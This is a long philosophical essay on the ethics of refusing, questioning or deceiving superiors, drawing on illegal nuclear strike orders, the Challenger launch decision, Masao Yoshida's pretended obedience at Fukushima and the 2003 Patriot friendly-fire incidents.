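A soldier who carries out a manifestly unlawful order is guilty of the crime. In *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders* (2018), the law professor Anthony Colangelo argues that some orders to use nuclear weapons are manifestly unlawful, so the people who receive them have a legal duty to disobey.

Colangelo concentrates on nuclear strikes near civilians and leaves contested cases aside. He does not claim that every use of nuclear weapons is illegal. The International Court of Justice declined to say that in 1996, and it left open the case of a state whose survival is at stake. Britain had told the court that a small nuclear weapon might lawfully hit warships at sea or troops in a thinly populated area.

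The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and to use no more destructive force than the aim requires. Colangelo thinks nuclear weapons change these calculations because of their blast and heat, the lifelong effects of radiation on survivors and their children, and the near impossibility of getting help to the wounded. He also cites the risk of widespread famine and psychological injury lasting for generations. He concludes that if conventional weapons could achieve the same or a similar military objective near civilians, an order to use nuclear weapons instead would most likely be manifestly illegal.

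For example, suppose an enemy command bunker lies beside a town. A conventional bomb has an 85% chance of destroying it and would kill 200 civilians, while a nuclear warhead has a 95% chance and would kill 60,000. Choosing the warhead raises the chance of success by ten percentage points but kills 59,800 more civilians, and it is hard to imagine a court accepting that. If the bunker is so deep that the conventional bomb has only a 5% chance of destroying it, Colangelo's comparison no longer settles whether a nuclear strike is legal. The strike may still be illegal because the civilian deaths are excessive, but deciding that takes more judgement.

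Colangelo recognises one possible exception, belligerent reprisal, in which a state may sometimes break the law of war to make an enemy stop breaking it. The reprisal must answer a serious violation that has already happened, be proportionate to it and end when it ends. Other means must have failed or be unavailable, and the aim must be to restore compliance, not to punish. He thinks this might excuse a nuclear reply to a nuclear attack on civilians. The exception fits a limited war better than an all-out one, because after a full-scale attack, destroying the enemy's cities would do little to restore compliance and would look much more like punishment.

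Colangelo's use of the word "manifestly" is in tension with a view he cites from the legal scholar Mark Osiel. Osiel holds that an order is not manifestly illegal if the soldier has to exercise situational judgement to see what is wrong with it. Deciding whether a conventional bomb would have done the job takes exactly that kind of judgement, so in Raz's terms the mistake could be enormous without being clear. Whether it is clear must depend on who is looking. A planner who can compare both options can see the problem immediately, but a crew that has only a string of letters and numbers cannot.

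### The rank at which someone could refuse

Colangelo accepts that most crews could not be liable. He compares a crew member who receives only strike coordinates to a citizen under a secret law. It would be unfair to punish either for failing to act on something they could not have known. He quotes General Robert Kehler, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, as writing that in many and perhaps most cases crews will not know the details of their target.

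The people who prepare the options know far more. Kehler describes five stages: developing an option, selecting targets, choosing weapons, taking legal advice and estimating other effects such as fire and radiation. Officers and lawyers at these stages know the targets and usually have time. They can refuse to put an unlawful strike on the president's list, and a successor who disagrees can reopen the question the next day. Colangelo points out that one of the Nuremberg trials, the High Command case, showed that an officer can be guilty of a crime without having carried out the act himself.

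But the planners do not know the circumstances in which a president will order a strike. They may have approved it as a response to a nuclear attack, and a president may order it years later to win a border dispute. Only the president and the few people around him will know why he is ordering it, so the duty to judge whether the circumstances justify it falls mainly on the chairman, senior staff and commanders who receive the order. They may have only minutes to decide, and if Blair is right about the direct line from the war room, the order could bypass some of them.

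Officers would have more time in the situation that worried Hering, a first strike by the United States. No enemy missiles would be on their way, so a senior officer could insist on an hour of legal review with much less risk than during an attack. The exception is when the president believes, rightly or wrongly, that the enemy is about to fire.

Colangelo calls keeping crews ignorant of the law and of their targets an abdication of duty, though he concedes that technical or security reasons may make it impractical to tell them. Even a well-informed crew could hardly carry out a legal review in the time it takes to decode a message. It would be easier to teach trainees which reviews every plan goes through and who, if anyone, must confirm on the day of a strike that it is lawful. That would reveal no targets and is close to what Hering asked for.

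### When the state makes an honest mistake

A crew that cannot judge an order may be safe from prosecution, but launching might still be wrong. Philosophers debate a similar problem in ordinary wars. On the traditional view, soldiers may fight when their state orders them to, even if the war is unjust. On the revisionist view, a soldier who kills for an unjust cause commits murder, even under orders.

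The philosopher David Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, defends a version of the traditional view. He compares the soldier to a jailer who has good reason to think that a court has convicted an innocent man. If the trial was fair and the court acted in good faith, many people think that the jailer should not let the prisoner out, because he would be acting as judge and jury too. The mistake is the court's, and Estlund suggests that a legitimate state's honest mistake about going to war may similarly be the state's, so that the soldier who obeys does no wrong. In earlier work he based this partly on the claim that a well-functioning democratic procedure tends to reach good decisions.

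Revisionists reply that killing is too serious for an order to excuse. To test this, Estlund imagines a country invaded by a million soldiers, most of them forced to fight by their government. Over the war they kill or severely injure 450,000 people, or 0.45 per soldier. At any given moment, hardly any of them are about to hurt anyone. Suppose also that the invaders would kill few people if nobody resisted. If only a threat of death or injury could justify killing, the defenders would have to leave nearly all of these soldiers alone and surrender their country. Many people find that hard to accept. Estlund adds that a private citizen might have no right to kill the same soldiers to protect national independence, in which case the order itself makes the killing permissible. He claims only that his view is reasonable, since each side has to accept something counterintuitive.

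He limits the argument to cases that meet five conditions. The state must have done everything one could expect to avoid an unjust war. It must have considered any relevant evidence the soldier has. It must reasonably believe that the enemy soldiers are in the wrong and part of a great threat. Killing them must be the only way to remove that threat, and it must be permissible if the state is right about the facts.

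An order to launch nuclear missiles would often fail these conditions. If the missiles would kill the inhabitants of a city, the killing may be impermissible even if the president is right about everything else. A state that lets one person order the strike within minutes, without asking anyone, has also probably not done everything one could expect of it. Hering was in effect asking whether the first condition held, and the Air Force refused to tell him.

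The jailer comparison also has a weakness. In *Fighting Unjust Wars*, Massimo Renzo (2025) points out that the prisoner lives under the authority of the court that convicted him, so he may himself have a duty to accept its verdict. Foreigners have no such duty to a state that mistakenly attacks them. The people living near a missile's target never agreed to suffer for an American president's mistakes, and no American institution represents them.

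### Permissible and still wrong

Renzo takes a position between the two camps. He thinks that soldiers have a real duty to obey a legitimate state acting in good faith, even when it is mistaken. Raz thought that an order excludes the soldier's own view of its merits, but Renzo thinks that it only creates a presumption in favour of excluding that view. A soldier must obey until he is justified in believing that the state has made a mistake and is sufficiently confident of it. He may then weigh the merits, and his duty not to kill innocent people will normally outweigh his duty to obey.

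Estlund objects that this takes no account of how bad the outcome would be. If obeying would contribute to "the imminent collapse of civilization", he writes, a soldier surely should not need extra confidence to refuse. Renzo answers that an order to fight might also be needed to prevent such a collapse, and that a state could not prevent it if its soldiers refused whenever they had some reason for doubt.

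This reply works better for conventional armies than for missile crews. An army that refuses to fight may lose the war that would have saved everyone. Once nuclear war has begun, however, firing more missiles will rarely save civilisation and could easily help to finish it. The exception would be a strike that destroyed enemy missiles before they left the ground. (Whether the expectation of obedience prevents war in the first place is a question about deterrence.)

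Another part of Renzo's view supports Hering more strongly. He holds that soldiers must actively examine an order when they have reason to suspect bias or error and a mistake could cause grave injustice. How much they must examine it depends on how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. Suppose an infantry order has a 1 in 10 chance of being mistaken and would kill 20 people, while a launch order has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would kill 10 million. The expected number of wrongful deaths is 2 for the first and 10,000 for the second, so the launch order calls for far more examination even though it is much less likely to be mistaken. A crew has no time to examine the order when it comes, so its members have to do what they can in advance. On this view, Hering was doing his duty when he asked his question.

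Renzo's threshold also has the awkward consequence that a government could secure its soldiers' obedience by telling them nothing, since soldiers who know nothing can never become confident that the state is mistaken. Renzo could reply that a government which deliberately prevents its soldiers from examining orders is acting in bad faith, and he thinks that an unjust order given in bad faith creates no duty to obey. But the crew may be unable to tell whether the government is withholding information to stop them from examining the order or for ordinary security reasons.

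Renzo and Estlund also disagree about a soldier who rightly obeys a mistaken order. Renzo says the soldier acts permissibly but still wrongs the people he kills. Estlund finds this needlessly paradoxical. He argues that if the soldier was permitted to kill, the state committed the wrong that the victims suffered. Renzo answers that the duty not to kill them keeps its force even when another duty takes priority, which explains why the soldier should feel regret and perhaps apologise. Both would give a crew in doubt much the same instructions, but they differ on what its members should think of themselves if they later learn that the order was a mistake. I find Renzo's description more believable, because a person who had helped to kill a million people by honest mistake would be wrong to see it as purely the president's concern.

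Two other philosophers challenged Renzo in the same symposium in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2025). Christopher Kutz imagines Jose, a soldier who fought in good faith in a war that turned out to be unjust, meeting Hana, a villager widowed by his actions. Jose cannot decently tell her that he was justified and that she should complain to his president. Kutz concludes that Jose had a duty to obey and a duty to resist, and that neither outranked the other. Renzo replies that in a real dilemma, whoever loses out has a fair complaint. If Jose had refused to fight because he was confident, with good reason, that the war was unjust, his fellow citizens could not fairly complain, so the duty to obey must have been weaker.

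Kutz raises an objection that is more damaging in the case of missiles. He doubts that soldiers of a generally just state would ever reach Renzo's threshold, because the government has an answer to every criticism, so in practice they would always obey. He thinks the model works better for orders within a war. A soldier must refuse to shell a building that he knows is only a hospital, but he may obey if he hears that it also stores weapons and sees nothing to contradict this. A missile crew has less information than this soldier, because nobody tells it what its target is.

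Thomas Christiano asks why a state should have any authority to order an unjust war, even by mistake. Renzo answers, as Raz did, that an authority is pointless if its orders bind only when they are correct. Christiano also thinks that Renzo excuses confident dissenters too easily. If a democracy debates a war at length and votes for it, the losing side may still owe it to their fellow citizens to go along, because refusing would treat their own judgement as worth more than everyone else's. But they also owe it to the victims not to fight, and Christiano sees no neat way to resolve this conflict.

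His democratic reason for obeying is much weaker when a launch is sudden. Nobody has debated or voted on the strike, so a crew member who refuses is not overriding the result of a debate among equals. But she is still defying an elected president, who has this power partly because Congress has left it with him.

### The American dispute over illegal orders

Refusing orders became a national controversy in November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress published a video telling service members that they can and must refuse illegal orders. All six had served in the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. President Trump called the video seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Defense Department investigated one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and in January 2026 it censured him and moved to reduce his retirement rank. Kelly sued, and in February a federal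 judge blocked the punishment, ruling that it probably violated his freedom of speech. The government appealed. Also in February, a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers.

The lawmakers had stated the law correctly but named no particular order, and their critics objected that this would encourage troops to distrust lawful orders. The rule is easy to apply to an order to shoot prisoners. It gives much less guidance when government lawyers have approved an order that a soldier thinks is part of something dangerous.

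In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Kurt Shulkitas (2026) argues that American military doctrine has no clear rule for such orders. He is concerned with "constitutional corrosion", his term for using lawful powers to disable an institution's independent role or to turn loyalty to an office into loyalty to a person or party. His examples include emergency powers with a real basis in statute and loyalty tests disguised as routine personnel decisions. Each step may be legal and look harmless, and a single officer usually sees only one of them.

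Shulkitas does not think officers should refuse these orders, because refusal would place military judgement above the elected government. He instead proposes a duty of "deliberative friction", under which an officer with a credible concern puts it in writing to the commander and copies an inspector general, an official who investigates complaints. The commander still decides whether to go ahead. If many officers do this, someone with a wider view can see whether their concerns form a pattern.

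Hering had done something similar half a century earlier. He put his concern in writing to his superiors and promised to carry out the order anyway. They used his letter to force him out, which shows a danger in the proposal. Federal law now protects lawful complaints to Congress and inspectors general against reprisals, but an officer may reasonably wonder how well it would protect their chances of promotion. Friction of this kind also takes days or weeks, so it suits a deployment of troops far better than a launch order, unless the officer raises the concern before any order is given.

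### Civilian control and asking in advance

The strongest objection to officers judging orders for themselves is that it endangers civilian control, which leaves decisions about war to elected leaders. Shulkitas cites several scholars who worry that American officers are increasingly willing to choose which lawful orders to follow. He writes that "a force swift to refuse is a catastrophe waiting for an opportunity," but he is equally worried about a force that will do whatever it is told.

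The objection applies to a general who blocks a nuclear launch, but the history of presidential control complicates it. In Wellerstein's account on Radiolab, President Truman learned after the bombing of Nagasaki that the army expected to have a third bomb ready in about a week. He ordered it to drop no more without his express permission, because he thought that officers who had a new weapon would use it. Presidential control of the bomb began as a way to prevent its use. An officer who refuses to fire takes a decision away from the president, as does one who fires without an order, but he does not cause the unauthorized use that Truman was trying to prevent.

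Secret arrangements can undermine civilian control more than open refusal does. Slate repeats a report that James Schlesinger, Nixon's secretary of defense, was so worried by the president's behaviour that he told commanders to check any unusual orders with him first. In the summer of 1974, Nixon had told two congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 60 million people would soon be dead. Schlesinger may have been right to worry. But if the report is true, an unelected official secretly gave himself a veto, and neither voters nor Congress could object because they didn't know about it. Hering had asked openly about checks on the president the year before, when Congress had time to create one.

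Asking early is also safer in other ways. If a trainee reveals unacceptable doubts, the Air Force can give him another job and train somebody else, but if he hides them, it may find out only when he refuses to turn his key. If ten trainees out of a hundred have serious doubts and asking about them ends careers, perhaps one will ask, and the other nine will go on duty without anyone knowing what they would do if ordered to launch.

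Defenders of the Air Force's approach argue that crews who debate their orders would weaken deterrence, since an enemy might conclude that the crews would not fire. This is a reasonable objection to debate during a launch, but a much weaker one to questions in a classroom. An enemy who hears that the Air Force dismisses everyone who asks might also wonder how many of the remaining officers are hiding doubts. In a 2017 email to Colangelo, Hering argued that deterrence would be more credible if launch officers could resolve their doubts beforehand.

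The Air Force may have been unwilling to answer because it had nothing reassuring to say. It screens and continually evaluates the people who handle nuclear weapons, but Wellerstein could find no equivalent check on the president. Blair told Rosenbaum that nobody had yet found an answer to Hering's question. The Air Force could still have told trainees that they would be relying on one person's judgement, and let those who could not accept this leave for other work without disgrace.

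## The Challenger launch and the Fukushima seawater

In January 1986, engineers tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Like Harold Hering, they objected openly and through the proper channels. Their managers overruled them, and the objection never reached the officials who had the final say. Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. In March 2011, Masao Yoshida, who ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, received an order to stop pumping seawater into a failing reactor. He pretended to obey and kept pumping. Many people credited him with stopping a disaster from getting worse, though later analyses suggest that hardly any of the water reached the reactor core. The two cases therefore don't show that deceiving one's superiors works better than arguing with them.

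### Rubber seals in the cold

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint kept the burning gas inside. The first ring had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. After that the rising pressure flexed the joint, and the second ring might no longer close the gap. Since 1982 NASA had classed the seal as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

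Roger Boisjoly worked on the seals at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. Six months before the accident, he warned in a memo, quoted in Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly*, that a failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He was worried about the cold. After the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), he found jet-black grease between the rings, where gas had leaked past the first one. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and he compared sealing the joint with stiff rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

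The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C). The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reproduces testimony about the telephone conference that Thiokol and NASA held the evening before. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. Somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that he had seen far more soot after the earlier cold launch. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he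 couldn't.

The managers had better data available, but they compared only the flights with seal damage, which hid the link between damage and cold. The Rogers Commission later counted all 24 earlier flights, including the undamaged ones. Heat had damaged the seals on three of the 20 flights with seals at 66°F or warmer, and on all four of the colder flights. If temperature had made no difference and the seven damaged flights had fallen at random among the 24, the four coldest would all have been among them only about once in 300 times.

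Lund told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Normally a contractor had to prove that its hardware was ready to fly. Nobody could have proved that the seals would fail. Five of them held even on the flight that killed the crew, as the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, remarked to Boisjoly. But a decision to wait requires far less than proof. A NASA manager expected morning temperatures in the fifties by Thursday, two days later. If the cold raised the chance of losing the shuttle by only 1 in 100, launching on schedule meant exposing seven people to that added risk to save two days.

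### Half an hour on mute

Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the company muted its line for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, and each gave up when he saw that he wasn't persuading them. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers agreed to recommend the launch. Their technical argument was that a ring with a large piece cut out of it had still sealed in tests, though this is weak evidence about a ring that is too stiff to move in time. The Commission concluded that the managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate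 a major customer".

Lund's switch to deciding as a manager did particular damage because it left none of the four decision-makers judging as an engineer. A company gives its head of engineering a say in such decisions to get an engineer's judgement, much as a rule requiring several officers' consent exists to get each officer's own view.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, took no part in the private discussion. When he heard the new recommendation, he said he would not sign it. NPR's *Remembering Allan McDonald* says that his job was to sign the launch form and that he risked his career by refusing. McDonald testified more modestly to the Rogers Commission that nobody had overruled him, that he was not sure what the normal procedure was, and that the recommendation should come from the people in Utah who understood the problem best. Mulloy said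 he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, which would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such documents. Kilminster signed this one and faxed it to Florida. McDonald's refusal therefore did not hold up the launch, and it broke no rule that anyone has identified.

McDonald went on arguing after the conference ended. He said that if he were launch director he would cancel, because of the cold seals, the ice on the pad and the storm driving away the ships meant to recover the boosters. The NASA managers told him these were not his problems, but that they would pass his concerns on.

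### After the objection fails

Boisjoly told the Commission that he had had his say, and that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. This is a strong position, because engineers raise doubts before many launches, and no shuttle would fly if nobody could settle their disagreements. But it holds only if the managers are weighing the evidence and not just the customer's displeasure. Boisjoly was harsher in *Ethical Decisions*, his essay on the disaster, where he called the private discussion an unethical forum for the decision.

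NASA heard the engineers object, then nothing for half an hour while the line was muted, then the company recommending a launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy had already said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. If Boisjoly had answered that the engineers still objected, he might have stopped the launch, but he would have had to contradict his own vice presidents in front of their customer.

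The objection also did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Mulloy and Reinartz considered it a booster problem that they had resolved at their own level. Late that night they telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the shuttle programme, about the recovery ships, but did not mention the argument about the seals. McDonald came in halfway through the call, heard them discuss the ships and the ice, and assumed they had already discussed the seals. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said they would not have launched if they had known. General Donald Kutyna, another member of the Commission, told Mulloy that after a two-hour argument with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

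An engineer whose objection has failed should therefore find out who rejected it. If Aldrich and Moore had listened to both sides and decided to launch, Boisjoly and McDonald could reasonably have accepted the decision. But Aldrich and Moore, whose decision it was, had never heard the objection. McDonald told the Commission that he had been "absolutely positive" that the matter had gone up the chain, because in his experience such things always did. His mistake is easy to forgive, but he could have discovered it with a five-minute call to Aldrich.

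Going outside the organisation is a bigger step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many ethicists think whistleblowing needs a justification because employees owe their firm some loyalty, though others see the relationship as a plain exchange of labour for money. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* gives the first conditions of the standard account, by the ethicist Richard De George: the firm must be about to do serious harm, and the employee must have told her immediate supervisor and, if the supervisor did nothing, taken it further up. She may then go public. She has a duty to do so only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial outsider, and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm and that she can fairly be asked to bear the consequences.

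By these criteria, Boisjoly had no duty to ring a newspaper at midnight. A reporter would have had to understand the joint, find a second source and publish before a launch planned for 9.38 in the morning. Suppose the chance of disaster was 10%, a newspaper had a 2% chance of stopping the launch, and a call to Aldrich had a 50% chance. With seven crew aboard, ringing the newspaper would save 0.014 lives on average, and ringing Aldrich 0.35. Ringing Aldrich would also have done the caller less harm. So De George's reasoning, though meant for disclosures to the public, here most strongly supports a telephone call inside the shuttle programme.

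The philosopher Michael Davis thinks De George's account fits the facts badly. Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that it faces a flood of exceptions. Challenger seems to be one of them, because the engineers' most important disclosures came after the crew was dead. At a closed hearing twelve days after the accident, a NASA official said only that Thiokol had had some concerns but had approved the launch. McDonald, sitting at the back, raised his hand and told the Commission that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. The company demoted him. It backed down after a congressman introduced a resolution threatening its NASA contracts, and it then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly also suffered for his efforts to set the record straight, which Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican (2020), in *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*,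 treat as part of a wider problem about where an organisation's responsibility ends and an individual's begins. (The Boisjoly among those authors is Russell, not Roger.)

Davis, quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, derives the duty to speak out "from complicity in wrongdoing" rather than from a duty to prevent harm. On his view, an employee must speak out when she believes that her firm is doing serious wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. If McDonald had stayed in his seat, he would have helped to falsify the record of an accident involving rockets he was responsible for. A duty to prevent harm explains his case less clearly, because it is not obvious what harm he was preventing.

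De George's defenders can fairly reply that the shuttle was going to fly again, and unless somebody explained why the joint had failed, another crew might have died in the same way. Davis's account also gives poor guidance for the night before the launch. McDonald had kept his name off the recommendation, and it is debatable whether he was still contributing to the wrong, but seven people were going to board the shuttle either way. A secretary who overheard the argument but had never worked on a booster would have had just as strong a reason to call Aldrich. Complicity does help explain why, after the accident, Thiokol's own engineers had a stronger duty to tell the Commission the truth than an outsider who knew it.

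### Pretended obedience at Fukushima

Thiokol's managers let NASA think that the company now spoke with one voice. At Fukushima, the man at the post did the misleading.

An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and its Unit 1 reactor lost its cooling. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), records that workers began pumping in fresh water from a fire engine at 5.46 the next morning. By noon they were running short. Masao Yoshida, the plant manager, ordered preparations to switch to seawater, which would ruin the reactor but could not run out, and TEPCO's president approved. At 3.36 in the afternoon an explosion in the reactor building damaged the hoses. According to TEPCO's timeline, word came over the teleconference at 6.05 that the industry minister had issued a legal order to inject seawater, and pumping began at 7.04.

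The order to stop came about twenty minutes later. The prime minister, Naoto Kan, had asked whether seawater might restart a nuclear chain reaction in the damaged fuel, and according to Wikipedia's *Masao Yoshida (nuclear engineer)*, TEPCO based its order on Kan's "mood". In testimony that the cabinet released in 2014, Yoshida told the government's inquiry that the call came from a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office. Kan denied that he or his government had ordered a halt.

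Yoshida could not openly ignore the order, because headquarters was listening. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of the inquiry's interim report from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, describes how staff in Tokyo followed the discussions at the plant's main table by teleconference. So he first took aside the man in charge of the pumping and told him to ignore what he was about to hear. Then he ordered aloud that the pumping stop. He testified that he had never meant to stop, since nobody could tell him when he would be allowed to start again.

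Yoshida had a strong case for pumping. Water can help a chain reaction along by slowing neutrons, but seawater does this no better than fresh water, and the plant had already put about 80,000 litres of fresh water into the reactor without anyone objecting. Without water, the fuel would certainly keep overheating. He also had more formal backing than the word "disobedience" suggests. *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt*, a news report in the Japan Disasters Digital Archive, notes that such an important decision normally needed approval from TEPCO's president. The president had approved the seawater at noon, and according to TEPCO's own timeline a minister had since ordered it. Yoshida defied an executive who was passing on an impression of what the prime minister wanted, and his lie was a more serious departure than the pumping.

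The truth took ten weeks to come out. On 21 May TEPCO announced that it had suspended the injection for close to an hour. The media reported that Kan had ordered the halt and suggested that the halt might have made the accident worse, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco now says reactor seawater injection wasn't halted* (2011). On 26 May the company said that the pumping had never stopped. A transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan shows that when a reporter asked the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, whether Yoshida had told the government of a suspension, Edano could not say. The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011) reported that some people criticised Yoshida for acting alone, while others thought he had kept the crisis from growing. TEPCO gave him a verbal reprimand.

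### Lying compared with refusing

Yoshida could have said over the teleconference that he would not stop. Openness lets superiors correct a mistaken refusal, as at the dam, but it also lets them overrule someone who is right. Suppose headquarters would overrule 80% of mistaken refusals and 20% of correct ones, and that both kinds of error do equal harm. If a plant manager is right in 70 of every 100 refusals and refuses openly, headquarters overrules 24 of his 30 mistaken refusals and 14 of his 70 correct ones, so being open does less harm than lying. If he is right in 95 of every 100, headquarters overrules 4 mistaken refusals and 19 correct ones, so lying does less harm. Openness and lying do equal harm when he is right 80% of the time.

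On those figures Yoshida may have been justified, since he knew far more about his reactor than anyone in Tokyo did. But people who are right 70% of the time often feel 95% sure. A rule that allows deception to anyone who feels certain enough would mostly be used by people who overestimate how reliable they are.

The calculation also leaves out how a lie damages the information other people rely on. Engineers in Tokyo who thought the pumps were idle would misread the gauges. Rising pressure in the reactor, for example, means something different if injected water is boiling off the fuel than if no water is going in. If they had sent workers to a spot that was safe only with the pumps off, or timed a release of steam using a wrong estimate of the water level, people could have been hurt even though Yoshida was right about the seawater. An open refusal doesn't create this risk. For these reasons,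 deception needs a stronger justification than refusal, even when both keep the pumps running.

Yoshida probably did not need to deceive anyone, because headquarters was more than 200 kilometres away and nobody there could switch off a fire engine in Fukushima. They could, however, have ordered his staff to do it over his head, on a line that the whole room could hear, and an argument about who was in charge might have used up time he did not have. That risk is a decent excuse for the lie for about an hour. By 8.20 that evening, TEPCO believed that pumping had resumed with the government's approval, so the truth could no longer have stopped the water. Yoshida's ten weeks of silence are much harder to defend than the lie, because during that time the company published a false timeline and the press blamed the prime minister for a halt that had never happened.

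### How much harm is enough

Many people think that lying is wrong in itself, whatever its effects. Immanuel Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Few people would go that far, or tell Yoshida to let a reactor melt rather than lie. But it is hard to make an exception for him without giving up the idea that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. Most people think, for instance, that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two others with the organs.

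Threshold deontology is meant to preserve both judgements. On this view, a prohibition holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good than harm, but it stops applying once enough is at stake. The threshold is higher for worse acts, so it might be permissible to lie to save one person, but to kill an innocent person only to save thousands.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has objected that any such threshold is arbitrary. If one may kill an innocent person to save 1,000 people but not 999, it is hard to see how one extra life could turn a murder into a permissible act. The view also seems to have absurd results. If 999 people were in danger, someone could make the killing permissible by pushing one more person into danger.

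One reply is that many real distinctions have blurred edges. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but three grains are not a heap and a million are. We may likewise not know exactly when a lie becomes permissible, but we can still be sure that Yoshida was permitted to lie to save a city and not to spare TEPCO some embarrassment. This is enough for most decisions at a post because, as with Raz's clear mistakes, recognising plain cases matters more than finding the exact line.

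Another reply removes the sudden jump by treating the threshold as the point at which the reasons for preventing the harm outweigh the reason against the act. If the reason against killing is as strong as the reason to save 1,000 lives, then killing to save 999 is only just wrong and killing to save 1,001 is only just permitted, so the extra lives make only a small difference. Critics answer that this replaces the prohibition with a strong reason that can be outweighed. That is partly true, but the view is still very different from counting lives, since it forbids killing one person to save two, or even 500. It also doesn't explain how strong the reason against killing is, and nobody has a good method for working that out.

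On this view, we should count only the harm that the lie at Fukushima could itself prevent, which was much less than the total harm at stake in the accident. Suppose an open refusal had a one-in-five chance of leading to an hour's halt, that the halt would have raised the chance of a far larger release of radiation by one percentage point, and that such a release would have killed 1,000 people. The lie would then have saved two lives on average. That is probably enough to justify a lie, but far too little to justify a killing. If the lie also endangered workers who relied on false readings, we have to subtract that risk.

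### The water that never arrived

TEPCO later found that much of the water from the fire engines had escaped through side branches in the pipework before it reached the reactors, although in 2011 Yoshida's pumping seemed to have helped cool the reactor. In 2016, researchers working on the plant's decommissioning estimated that practically none of the water pumped into Unit 1 before 23 March 2011 had helped cool the core. TEPCO's reconstruction also suggests that most of the fuel in Unit 1 had melted by the morning of 12 March, hours before the seawater was ready. Stopping the pumps for an hour that evening would have made almost no difference.

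If people should judge a departure by its result, Yoshida deserves neither the praise nor most of the blame he received. That seems wrong, because he could not have known where the water was going. Petrov's case also raised this problem, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named "moral luck" in the 1970s. In one of Nagel's examples, two people drive equally carelessly, but a child runs in front of only one of them. We blame the driver who kills the child far more, although the only difference between the two was outside their control.

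It is fairer and safer to judge people in dangerous jobs by what they had reason to believe than by how their decisions turned out, which depends partly on luck. NASA had judged its seals by results for years. Each safe landing with soot past the first ring seemed to prove that the shuttle could survive the damage, and managers came to treat it as an acceptable risk. On the night before the launch, Mulloy thought it mattered that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing rules. But if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen more than a third of the time. The engineers' objection would have been just as sound if Challenger had landed safely, but almost everyone would have drawn the wrong lesson from the flight.

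Results still matter in other ways. A disaster is a good reason to examine a decision nobody would otherwise have looked at. People also feel answerable for what they were involved in, even when they acted well. McDonald, who had argued against the launch until nearly midnight, called his daughter in tears after the explosion and said, "I feel like it's my fault." Williams called this kind of feeling agent-regret and thought something would be wrong with a person who never felt it. McDonald's daughter was right to tell him not to blame himself, but we would probably think less of him if he had felt only what a spectator felt.

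Given what he knew, Yoshida was right to keep the pumps running, even though the water was later found to have gone elsewhere. By the same standard, his lie counts against him. No one is known to have been harmed by relying on his false report, but he couldn't have known that no one would be.

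## The Patriot missile crews of 2003

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Both times the computer misidentified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. Unlike Stanislav Petrov, who doubted his computer, the soldiers on duty let the engagements go ahead. But they had very little time and almost no evidence against what their screens showed, so it is doubtful whether they had a duty to override the machine.

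### What the machine left to the crew

A Patriot battery's radar searches the sky, and its computer classifies what the radar finds. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, the batteries in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

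The computer identified hostile missiles mainly by how they flew. It also checked whether the object answered an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery transmits a signal and equipment aboard a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. A missing reply is weak evidence, since the equipment may be broken, but the computer counted it as one sign of a missile.

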